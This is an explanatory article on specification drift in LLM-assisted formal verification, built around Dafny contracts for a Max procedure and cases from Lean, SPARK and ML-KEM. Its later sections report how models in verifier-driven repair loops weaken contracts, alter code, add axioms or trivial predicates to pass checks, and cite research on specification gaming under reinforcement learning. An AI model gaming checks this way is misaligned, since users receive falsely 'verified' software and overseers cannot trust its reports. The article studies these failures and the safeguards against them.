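# Specification drift in LLM-assisted formal verification

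## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written description of what it should do, on every permitted input, and having a machine check the proof. Engineers have used it on an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic libraries. For most of its history, only a few specialists did it, because the proofs were long and very expensive. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write many of these proofs. They often write the program as well, and sometimes the description it must meet.

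A machine-checked proof shows that a program satisfies a formal specification. If the specification differs from the intended behavior, the proof can be valid and the program still wrong. *Specification drift* is any such difference, whether it arises when someone first translates the intent into logic, when a model repairs a failed proof, or during later changes.

### Four artefacts and the links between them

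Suppose a programmer asks for a procedure that returns the largest number in a list. That request is the *requirement*, which describes what the user wants, usually in ordinary language. The *specification* restates it in a language a machine can check. The *code* is the procedure itself, and the *proof* is an argument that the code meets the specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine-written specifications, divides an LLM's work into three successive steps: deriving a specification from the requirement, writing code for it, and proving the code correct. A theorem prover gives definite feedback on the code and the proof, but that feedback is useful only if the specification captures what the user meant.

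| Link | Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and specification | Does the formal statement mean what the person wanted? | Human judgement, with help from tests |
| Specification and code | Does the code meet the statement on every permitted input? | A proof |
| Proof and its claim | Does every step of the proof follow? | A machine |
| Code and running program | Does the computer execute the thing the proof is about? | Further proofs about compilers and hardware, and otherwise trust |

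A machine-checked proof may be about different code from the code that runs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, describe an LLM that reads a TypeScript program and writes a version of it in Lean, a language for proofs. Because the Lean version is the LLM's interpretation of the program, it may lack an error path that the original has, and every theorem about it will still pass. In their account, a checker therefore doesn't establish whether the formal model represents the implementation or whether the specification is what people want.

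### Contracts and Hoare triples

The usual notation for linking a specification to code comes from Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced a three-part statement that textbooks now write as {P} C {Q}. It means that if the *precondition* P is true of the program's variables when the code C starts, the *postcondition* Q will be true of them when C finishes.

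The word "when" makes the guarantee conditional on the program finishing, as Hoare's own worked example shows. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0; then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves that at the end r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q, with no precondition beyond the assumption that all the numbers are non-negative integers. If y is 0, the loop subtracts zero forever and the program never returns anything. The triple is still true, because it covers only runs that finish.

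Logicians call this *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* adds that the program finishes whenever the precondition holds, which for the division program requires the precondition y > 0. Hoare described his theorem as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program's correctness. A reader who took "proved correct" at face value would not have realized that the program might never finish.

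A *contract* is the specification of one procedure: its precondition, its postcondition and what it may change. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has keywords for each part. Koenig and Leino, in *Getting Started with Dafny*, describe its aim as code that is free of runtime errors and also does what the programmer intended. The intention reaches Dafny only through the contract, which for the largest number in a list looks like this:

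```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
```

The method takes a list of integers `s` and returns an integer `m`. The `requires` line is the precondition that the list has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines form the postcondition that `m` is in the list and that no element is greater than `m`. *Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, explains that Dafny checks the precondition at every call to the method, and that the method's body may assume it. Without the precondition, the contract would be impossible to meet, since an empty list has no element to return.

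This contract allows only one answer. If m and n both satisfied it, both would be in the list, so m ≤ n and n ≤ m, and they would be equal. Other good contracts can allow several answers. *Software Specification*, a set of university slides on Dafny, has a method `between` that may return any integer strictly between two others. The contract for `Max` also omits some things a person might care about, such as a limit on running time.

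### Stronger and weaker contracts

One contract is *stronger* than another if it demands less of the caller, or guarantees more on return, or both. In symbols, the contract with precondition P and postcondition Q is at least as strong as the one with P′ and Q′ when P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. Hoare's *rule of consequence*, which he gave as two separate rules, connects this ordering to proofs:

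> If {P} C {Q} holds, P′ implies P, and Q implies Q′, then {P′} C {Q′} holds.

A proof of a postcondition is also a proof of every weaker one. Without the line `ensures m in s`, the contract for `Max` requires only that no element exceed the result. Any code that met the original contract still meets this one, but so does code that finds the maximum and adds one to it, which is useless to someone who wanted the largest number in the list.

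Adding a precondition also weakens a contract. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports an experiment by Kim Morrison, a colleague of de Moura at the organisation that develops Lean. Claude converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original at every compression level. The formal theorem also assumes that the data is smaller than one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes), a limit nobody asked for. De Moura, who created Lean, calls it an artefact of the proof; the model chose a bound that was sufficient to complete the argument. The limit is probably harmless, and de Moura discloses it. But he summarises the theorem in one sentence as showing that decompression "always" returns the original data, and the exception appears only in the formal statement and the explanation after it.

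Under this rule, correct code may fail if its contract is strengthened by mistake, which somebody will notice, but code that met the original contract will still pass if the contract is weakened by mistake. De Moura argues that trying to prove a property exposes wrong assumptions, because they appear as proof obligations that nobody can discharge. This is true of assumptions that make a specification too strong or make it contradict the code, but it doesn't help with a missing guarantee, which generates no obligation.

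Verified callers provide a partial remedy. If another verified procedure calls `Max` and relies on the result being in the list, deleting that guarantee will break the caller's proof. But an outermost procedure has no verified caller to provide this check, and its contract is usually the one the user cares about.

### How the machine checks, and what the language model does

Dafny is a *verifier* that relies on an automatic solver. It translates the program and its contracts into a simpler intermediate language called Boogie, then generates *verification conditions*, which are logical formulas that, if all true, guarantee that the code meets its contract. For `Max`, one such condition is roughly "if the list was non-empty and these instructions have run, then `m` is in the list". An external program called an SMT solver then looks for values that would make a formula false. If it can show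 that there are none, the condition holds for every input, including inputs no tester would have tried. The programmer supplies the contracts and some hints, such as loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass of a loop), and the proof search is otherwise automatic. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, explains in the retrospective *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that solvers use heuristics to handle formulas containing "for all", and that merely renaming identifiers can make a previously successful proof fail or time out. A rejection may therefore mean that the code is wrong, that the contract is wrong, or only that the solver could not complete the proof.

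In a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user supplies the argument for a mathematical statement of any kind. Tools inside the assistant help to find the steps. These tools can be large and complicated because a small program called the *kernel* checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that one can therefore ignore bugs in the search and rely on the checker alone. Lean's kernel is small enough that other people have written their own. Lean (2026), in slides on the system, lists independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree, one of them has an error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug in Lean's kernel.

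Language models work with both kinds of tool in the same way. The model proposes a proof, the tool checks it, and the model repairs what failed. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), from the formal methods company Galois, describes this cycle for Lean. The model writes a first version, runs the build, reads the error messages, works out what might be wrong, edits the proof and runs the build again. Lean's strictness makes it exhausting for people but gives the model detailed feedback at every turn. By early 2026 the cycle could run unattended for hours. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof for one stage of a Rocq compiler in about four days. The researcher in charge told it which obligation to prove next and explained the reasoning in plain English when it got stuck, but wrote no proof code. The same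 researcher had earlier spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

Machine checking does not require trust in the model. Donaldson argues that anything a model makes up can at worst waste time, because the kernel rejects a false proof and a verification engine rejects an invariant that does not hold. But he adds that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions it depends on.

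### Proofs have become cheap

Until recently the exception was a side issue, because the proof took far more work. Kleppmann (2025), in the December blog post *Prediction*, illustrated the effort with the seL4 operating-system kernel. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about half a person-day for every line of code. Kleppmann predicted that language models would reduce this effort so much that formal verification would enter ordinary software engineering. The hard part would then be defining the specification and knowing whether "the properties that were proved are actually the properties that you cared about". He expected models to help with that too, by translating between formal and natural language, and he thought the risk of losing something in translation was manageable.

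His prediction about cost proved right within a year. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

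The October result shows what is left for people to check. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifications for this kind of work, reports that the proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq and need essentially no manual review. Each library already had *fuzz harnesses*, small test programs that feed it large numbers of generated inputs, and the project used each harness as the definition of correct behaviour instead of writing a separate specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such entry points. They establish that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the program exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

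That is a strong guarantee about crashes, but it covers the correctness of a library's output only as far as the harness checks it. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original, so their proofs also cover the round trip. If a harness only calls a function and discards the output, a function that returns wrong results without crashing still satisfies the specification. *Pre-QED* itself suggests that harnesses written for testing may be poorly suited to verification.

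### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether the code meets the specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification is the right one. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls the two "entirely separate" and argues that better languages won't merge them because, for most software, whether a specification is faithful depends on something in the outside world that a technical tool can't decide. Hoare made the same point when he introduced his proof technique. He held that the most important property of a program is whether it does what its user intended, and he offered the technique for cases where someone can describe those intentions rigorously. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, the last of them meant for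 deliberately deceptive proofs, but even that check is meaningful only if the theorem statement is correct.

People in the field disagree about how much work validation leaves. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay from Stanford, takes a hopeful view, in which a person checks the short, readable part of the argument, the machine checks the long, mechanical part, and checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Kleppmann likewise thinks that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura offers a shortcut for some programs, which is to write a slow version that is obviously right, use it as the specification, and have the model prove a fast version equivalent to it. Donaldson is more cautious. He has found the mathematics of specification harder than an older generation of advocates claimed when they said it was easy for any practising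 engineer. Tolmach and Klaus point out that seL4 needed years of expert work on its specification before any proof mattered.

The hopeful view seems right for `Max`, whose contract is three lines long and uses only lists and integers. It is less certain for larger developments, because a theorem's meaning depends on its definitions. The Galois experiment formalized a research paper on concurrent programs, and more than 60% of the resulting Lean code was definitions. The experiment's author trusted the theorems, which Lean had checked. The definitions looked plausible, but being certain of them would have required auditing the whole formalization by hand. The worst mistakes in that project were the model's misunderstandings that caused no build errors. The model wrote them into its comments and relied on those comments in later rounds.

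## How can a valid proof support the wrong claim?

A requirement and a specification each allow some behaviour and forbid the rest. For a procedure that returns the largest number in a list, a behaviour is an input list paired with an output number. For the input [5,3,7], the requirement allows only the output 7. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026), a benchmark of specification writing for the Rust verifier Verus, defines a faithful specification as one that accepts exactly the behaviour the informal description allows. If a specification accepts more than that, incorrect code can pass verification.

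Inputs that the precondition excludes need some care. The verifier checks nothing about them, so the contract in effect permits every output there. A contract with precondition P and postcondition Q therefore permits the output y on the input x when

> P(x) implies Q(x, y).

A contract is *too weak* if it permits an input-output pair that the requirement forbids, and *too strong* if it forbids a pair that the requirement allows. It can be both, on different inputs. Many papers speak of soundness and completeness instead, but they use the words in opposite senses. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing that the requirement forbids, while Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls it sound if it doesn't reject valid implementations.

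The faithful contract for `Max` requires a non-empty list and guarantees that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. Small changes to that contract produce every class of drift:

| Change to the contract | Class | Code that then verifies | Result on [5,3,7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete both guarantees | Missing | Return 0 | 0 |
| Delete "the result is in the list" | Too weak | Return the maximum plus one | 8 |
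| Delete "no element exceeds it" | Too weak | Return the first element | 5 |
| Accept only lists of length one | Too weak | Return the first element | 5 |
| Add a precondition that contradicts the existing one | Vacuous | Anything, such as return 0 | 0 |
| Write "no element is below it" for "no element exceeds it" | Simply wrong | Return the minimum | 3 |
| Copy the guarantee from a loop that skips the last element | Misled | That loop | 5 |
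| Require the result to be greater than every other entry | Too strong | None, since [7,7] has no such entry | – |

### Missing and weak guarantees

If a specification has no postcondition, Dafny still checks that the code terminates and never reads past the end of a list, but it doesn't check what the code returns, so a procedure that always returns 0 passes. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found that more than a fifth of the machine-generated Java specifications that passed a verifier had no postcondition.

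A proof can also establish less than the word "verified" suggests. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in prover. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. The proofs establish that selected cryptographic routines produce the right output, but for the rest of the code they establish only the absence of run-time errors. Philipp reports that tests with known answers, trials against other implementations and human review of the specifications revealed defects that the prover could not detect.

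Sometimes a whole module has no specification. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attack on lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura presented. The proofs cover compression and decompression but not the module that reads ZIP archives. That module takes a size from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose header gives a size of several exabytes crashes the program.

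A weak guarantee is harder to spot than a missing one, because everything it states is true of the right answer. For example, "no element exceeds the result" is true of the maximum, but also of any larger number. A reviewer who checks only whether it holds for the maximum will miss this. Lahiri gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a Dafny contract for a method that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The contract guaranteed that everything in the result appears in both arrays and that the result has no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but an empty result satisfies both conditions whatever the arrays contain. The contract should also have guaranteed that every element in both arrays appears in the result.

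*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder case from a benchmark whose labels came from a language model. A method computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The benchmark labels the method's contract strong, although the postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. Silva and colleagues replaced the method's body with one that always returns 0, and it verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462.

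### A tighter precondition weakens the contract

Suppose a model narrows the precondition of `Max` to lists of length one and leaves both guarantees unchanged. Code that returns the first element now verifies, since the only element of a list is also its largest. On [5,3,7], that code returns 5. The new requirement restricts the caller and leaves the code fewer inputs to handle, even though it makes the contract look stricter. In the formula above, "P(x) implies Q(x, y)" is automatically true wherever P(x) is false, so narrowing P lets more programs satisfy the formula. Dafny would reject a verified caller that passes in three numbers, but it wouldn't stop a script outside the verified code from doing so.

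The effect of a faulty contract on verification is easy to get backwards, even with careful definitions. Agarwal and colleagues use the example of a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. One of their faulty contracts requires the array to be strictly increasing, which excludes [10,20,20,20,30]. Another has a postcondition that forbids −1, the correct answer when the number is absent. They class both as incomplete and warn that an incomplete specification may cause a correct program to fail. The warning fits the second contract but not the first, under which a correct search still verifies. A search that returns any 20 it finds also verifies under the first contract, because a strictly increasing array never has more than one. The opposite mistake is a precondition that constrains only the array's length. It admits unsorted arrays, which makes the contract too strong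 for an ordinary binary search to meet.

A contract's precondition and postcondition can both be wrong. Misu and colleagues show a machine-written contract for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition promises only that a lowercase letter becomes some uppercase letter, so a method that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. Misu and colleagues describe the repairs as going in opposite directions, since one strengthens the postcondition and the other weakens the precondition, but both strengthen the contract as a whole.

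If a precondition is so narrow that no input satisfies it, the proof is vacuous. An author who wants to limit `Max` to non-empty lists with fewer than 1,000 elements might type 1 instead of 1,000 by mistake. No non-empty list has fewer than 1 element, so the precondition is a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Dafny accepts every body, including one that returns 0, and the proof is valid but doesn't apply to any run of the program.

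Silva and colleagues distinguish such a *vacuous* specification from an *infeasible* one, in which some permitted input has no acceptable output. `Max` without its precondition is infeasible because an empty list has no maximum. In Dafny, no code verifies against an infeasible contract, so the user at least sees a failed proof. But a proof about specifications alone can succeed even when they are infeasible. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that accepts a model's specification if the model can prove that exactly the same programs satisfy it and a human-written reference. If no program can satisfy either specification, the proof succeeds whatever they contain. The audit found two such proofs.

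Infeasible specifications often come from a small logical slip. A common one among the faulty references in CLEVER was writing "and" instead of "implies". In the contract for `Max`, this changes "if x is in the list, then x is at most m" to "x is in the list and x is at most m". Because the statement applies to every integer x, it now requires the list to contain all the integers.

### Contracts that describe the wrong thing

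If an author reverses the comparison in `Max`, the contract describes the minimum. For [5,3,7], it permits 3 and forbids 7, so it is both too weak and too strong. It would still pass a natural test of quality, that every permitted input has exactly one acceptable output, because each non-empty list has exactly one minimum. Silva and colleagues call a specification that passes this test strong, but they point out that it can still describe behaviour that nobody intended. A weak specification is not always wrong either, since some requirements, like that of the method `between`, allow several answers.

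A specification can be wrong even when the code is correct. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), written during a public dispute between the two companies, describes an example in a library for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification has two neighbouring functions that round this way. The first correctly adds 1,664 before dividing by 3,329. The second divides by a power of two but also adds 1,664, apparently because the author copied the constant. When the divisor is 2, the second function turns 0 into 832, while the standard and the library's Rust code both give 0. Trying to prove that the code met the specification would have failed and revealed the mismatch, but according to Symbolic Software,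 the build accepted that module's proofs without checking them.

Even a full check passes when the code is wrong and the specification matches it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a requirement together with a C program that might be faulty. They argue that a specification must be judged against the requirement, so a faithful one should make verification of a faulty program fail. A *misled* specification describes what the faulty program does, so verification succeeds.

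Suppose the code for `Max` starts with the first element and loops over the rest, but stops one element early. On [5,3,7] it never reaches the 7 and returns 5. A model that derives the contract from this loop may guarantee that the result is in the list and that no element before the last exceeds it. Both the faulty code and correct code meet this contract, because 7 also satisfies both conditions, so judged only by the results it allows, the contract is too weak. A contract that copied the loop more closely would add that, in a list of two or more, the result comes from before the last position. This contract permits 5 and forbids 7, so if a programmer later fixed the loop, the verifier would reject the corrected code.

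A contract that is too strong doesn't let wrong code through by itself, but a bad fix can make it too weak. *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written specifications, includes a specification for building a tree from a list that rejects correct results because it makes an assumption about how the output is represented. Requiring the maximum of a list to be strictly greater than every other entry is a similar mistake. The requirement looks natural and works for [5,3,7], but Dafny considers every list, and no answer satisfies it for [7,7], so correct code fails. If a precondition is added that all entries differ, the verifier accepts the code, but the contract is now too weak because it guarantees nothing for [7,7].

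### Drift that the contract does not show

A contract can keep its exact wording while its meaning changes. Larger projects give names to conditions they use often, so the two guarantees of `Max` might shrink to one line, `ensures IsMax(s, m)`. Everything then depends on a definition that may be in another file:

```dafny
predicate IsMax(s: seq<int>, m: int) { true }
```

This predicate is true of every list and every number, so code that returns 0 verifies. An empty definition like this is easy to recognise once somebody opens the file, but an altered one is harder to spot. If `IsMax` originally compared m with every element, and an edit stops the comparison one position early, the loop that returns 5 starts to verify even though the contract hasn't changed. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports a real case in which a model proved its specification equivalent to the reference because both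 relied on the same faulty helper definition. The automatic status reports missed the problem, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the results by hand.

Axioms have a similar effect. In Lean, as *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains, the body of a definition fixes its meaning, while an axiom is a global assumption that later proofs can use as though someone had proved it. Dafny has an equivalent:

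```dafny
lemma {:axiom} FirstIsLargest(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= s[0]
```

The lemma has no proof, and the marker `{:axiom}` makes Dafny accept it without one. Code that invokes the lemma and returns the first element now verifies against the original contract for `Max`, but it still returns 5 for [5,3,7]. Dafny has proved only that the code is correct if the first element of every list is the largest, and this condition appears nowhere in the contract. Because the lemma is false, a proof can use it to derive a contradiction and then anything else. Dafny has several ways to accept a claim without proof. Silva and colleagues forbid them in the proofs that their tool accepts: `assume` statements, the `{:axiom}` marker, a marker that switches verification off, and lemmas or methods without a body.

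Other assumptions don't appear in the source files because they concern the hardware and software that run the program. The Ethereum Foundation describes a Lean verification that relies on a formal model of the RISC-V processor. Its list of what a reader still has to trust includes the theorem statements, any axioms and hypotheses, the tools that bring the code and processor model into Lean, and Lean's runtime if anyone executes the program there.

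The lean-zip experiment exposed a fault in that last item. Its author stripped the proofs and documentation from lean-zip and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory error in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code underneath every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to a tiny value, and the program then reads far more data into the reserved space than it can hold. The round-trip theorem remains true of Lean's mathematical byte arrays, which have no such limit.

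An assumption about the environment can also hold on one machine and fail on another. An earlier post by Symbolic Software (2026) describes a fault in the same cryptographic library that appeared only on processors without built-in instructions for the hash function SHA-3. On those processors, the library used an unverified substitute that passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted the hashes.

### When drift enters and what record it leaves

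The first translation, from ordinary language into a specification, often requires choosing between several readings of a request. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1,2,3,2,4], the answer could be [1,2,3,4], with one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], with every repeated number removed. A model picks a reading without asking, and a proof of the first doesn't help a user who meant the second. This step also leaves the poorest record. At best, somebody has saved the request beside the first version of the specification, and there is no earlier, correct version to compare it with. The wrong rounding constant in the ML-KEM specification was there from the file's first commit, made in August 2024 with the message "spec", so a search through the file's history for the change that introduced the mistake would have found only the file's creation.

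**Proof repair.** When a proof fails, a model may edit the contract as well as the proof. The one-gibibyte limit in lean-zip's theorem is a harmless example. This kind of drift can be very well documented, because each round produces a new version of the file and a message from the verifier. Comparing the agreed contract with the one in the finished proof takes seconds, but the reader must know that an extra `requires` line weakens the guarantee, and must also check helper definitions and axioms. Most of this evidence is lost if the project keeps only the final file. Wang and colleagues let models revise specifications of faulty programs over several rounds. GPT-5.5's rate of faithful specifications was highest after the first round and fell in later ones, so for some programs the last version was worse than an earlier, discarded one.

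Repair can also change the program. Misu and colleagues found verified outputs in which the model had altered the code it was supposed to specify. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) blocks this with a check that compares versions of the program and rejects any change to its logic while the model works on the proof.

A commit message is weaker evidence than a comparison of files. Symbolic Software points to a commit in the ML-KEM library titled "remove admit", where *admit* is a command that accepts a claim without proof. The commit replaced such commands with lemmas, one of which falsely states that numbers from 0 to 4,095 each fit in a single bit. The lemma remained because the default build skipped the proofs in slow modules, including this one. The project's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

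Code can stop meeting a requirement while still satisfying an unchanged specification. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The implementation executed each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. In that study, researchers wrote a small patch that disabled the removal of duplicate requests, and the patched system still verified. The specification had this gap from the start, but it did no harm until the code changed. For such a change, the project's history shows edited code, an unchanged specification and a successful verification, just as it would for a harmless optimisation.

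The requirement can change as well. If the list holds sensor readings, and the user learns that any reading above 6 is a fault and should be ignored, the right answer for [5,3,7] becomes 5. Neither the code nor the specification has changed, so the code still returns 7 and still verifies. The only record of the drift is wherever the user mentioned the new rule, perhaps in an email.

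## Why does automated proving push specifications away from the intent?

A verifier checks a specification, a program and a proof against one another, but not against what the user asked for. If a system is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts, and can edit all three, it can get the same reward by proving that the code does what the user asked, by weakening the specification until the existing code meets it, or by changing the code to fit a wrong specification.

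By the rule of consequence, a program that meets a contract also meets every weaker one. Apart from quirks of the solver, weakening a procedure's contract can therefore turn a failed check of that procedure into a success but never the reverse. Even if a system made edits at random and kept those the verifier accepted, its contracts would tend to become weaker.

This effect grows stronger as the real proof gets harder. Suppose each round of repair has a chance p of producing a real proof and a chance q of producing an accepted but weakened contract, and work stops at the first acceptance. If the rounds are independent, a fraction q/(p + q) of the accepted results are weakened. If q is 1%, about 5% of accepted results are weakened when p is 20%, and a third are weakened when p is 2%.

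### One failed proof and its possible repairs

Here is the contract for `Max` again, with a first attempt at the code that contains a common mistake:

```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
{
  m := 0;
  for i := 0 to |s|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> s[j] <= m
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
  }
}
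```

The code starts its search from 0, so for [−5,−3,−7] it returns 0, which is not in the list. Dafny reports that it could not prove `m in s`. In the next round the model fixes the code by starting from `s[0]`, but Dafny reports the same failure. After a loop, Dafny relies only on the invariants, and none of them includes `m in s`.

The message is the same for a bug and for a missing proof step. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes this difficulty for systems that generate everything together: a failure may come from the specification, the code or the limits of the prover. A model that has just fixed the code and gets the same error could easily conclude that the guarantee is at fault. Several edits can end with Dafny accepting the file:

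| Edit | Result for [−5,−3,−7] | Part of the requirement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Start from `s[0]` and add the invariant `m in s` | −3 | None |
| Start from 0 and delete `ensures m in s` | 0 | The result must be in the list |
| Start from `s[0]` and delete `ensures m in s` | −3 | The same guarantee, so a later edit can break the code unnoticed |
| Start from 0 and require every number to be positive, with an invariant to match | 0 | Every list that contains zero or a negative number |
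| Start from 0 and have Dafny accept `m in s` without proof | 0 | None from the contract, but nobody has proved it |

The first repair takes a correct diagnosis and two coordinated edits, while the second takes one deletion.

A model can also change correct code to match a wrong contract. If the first translation reversed the comparison, so that the contract describes the minimum, correct code for the maximum will fail verification. A model that treats the contract as fixed will then reverse the comparison in the code, and Dafny will accept a procedure that returns the smallest number.

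### Contracts read off the code

Drift can also occur without any reward, when the model sees the code while writing the specification. The code is precise and the request is vague, so the model tends to describe the code. If the code is faulty, the specification then describes the faulty behavior. For the faulty `Max`, the specification could guarantee that the result is at least 0, that it is either 0 or in the list, and that no element exceeds it. For [−5,−3,−7], these conditions permit 0 and forbid −3, the correct maximum.

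Researchers often give the model little to go on besides the code. In *VeriAct*, Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026) renamed every Java class in their benchmarks to `Solution` and every method to `solve()`, so that models would have to reason from the code instead of guessing the answer from a name like `BinarySearch`. The renaming also removed the main clue to what the code's author meant.

The two causes reinforce each other because, when the code is faulty, a loop that stops once the verifier accepts will discard a contract that matches the intent and keep one that matches the faulty behavior.

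### Safeguards in repair loops

Houdini, a tool from 2001, repairs specifications by deletion alone, without a language model. It starts with a large set of annotations built from templates and removes each one that the verifier refutes. Misu and colleagues ran it on 120 Java methods, and 86% of the results passed the verifier. They then tested whether each postcondition accepted at least half of a set of known correct outputs and rejected at least half of a set of altered ones. Only 2% passed both the verifier and this test, partly because the templates can't express much. For SpecGen, which prompts a language model and repairs its output, 54% passed the verifier and 24% passed both.

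Misu and colleagues also criticise earlier language-model tools for not checking whether the model has silently altered the given code to fit its specification. They don't measure how often this happens, and their experiments concern weak contracts. They first tried automatically rewriting the prompts to increase verifier acceptance. This raised the simplest prompt's pass rate from 40% to 47% on one benchmark and barely changed the pass rates of the better prompts.

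VeriAct proposes an agent of the same name that receives the results of the output test along with the verifier's errors, and revises the contract until both are satisfactory or it runs out of rounds. Compared with the best optimised prompts, the agent raised the share of methods that passed both checks by 5 percentage points on one benchmark and 12 on the other. Most of the useful revisions came after the verifier had accepted a contract that the output test showed to be too loose. However, the same test supplied both the feedback and the final score, so some of the gain may come from fitting the test.

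*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson et al., 2026) gives the model a fixed specification and up to 20 rounds to write the code and the proof. Before Dafny runs, one check confirms that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still in the file, and another rejects commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof. A second model then looks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a predicate so that it is always true. The clause check, as described, allows new clauses because helper methods need them. By itself, it would also allow an extra precondition on the main method, which would weaken the contract. The final scoring has a separate rule against modifying the specification.

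AxDafny solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Models had helped draft the problems' specifications, so Breen and colleagues checked those too. They found no missing or trivially true postconditions in the released set. They also replaced method bodies with ones that return a constant or empty output, and none of these verified in the 234 problems where the test applied. But a model that compared the draft specifications with the original problem statements flagged 14 that needed correcting. One described a selection of objects without forbidding duplicates. A search for trivial postconditions would have missed this because the contract did constrain the output, but too loosely.

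Even with the contract fixed, a system can sacrifice whatever the contract omits. Breen and colleagues compiled AxDafny's 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems and ran them on the competition's tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Some of the slowness comes from Dafny's translation to Python, but Breen and colleagues also point out that an agent can choose an algorithm that is easier to verify but slower to run. A competitor would treat speed as a requirement, but the contract didn't include it.

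A shortcut can also make a check meaningless without weakening the contract. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model writes the eligibility rule for a clinical trial as a predicate, and another writes a method from its own reading of the same criteria. A successful proof is meant to show that the two readings agree. In one case, the method called the first model's predicate, so the proof was trivial and there was no second reading. An audit of every agreement in four configurations found only this case, and removing it lowered the agreement rate in its configuration from 14.3% to 13.2%.

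### Verifier acceptance as a training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well, so the model can learn to repeat a shortcut that a repair loop first found by luck. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studied a broader version of this problem, in which models score well on a task by doing something its designers didn't intend. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate of this behavior, and countermeasures applied after training reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

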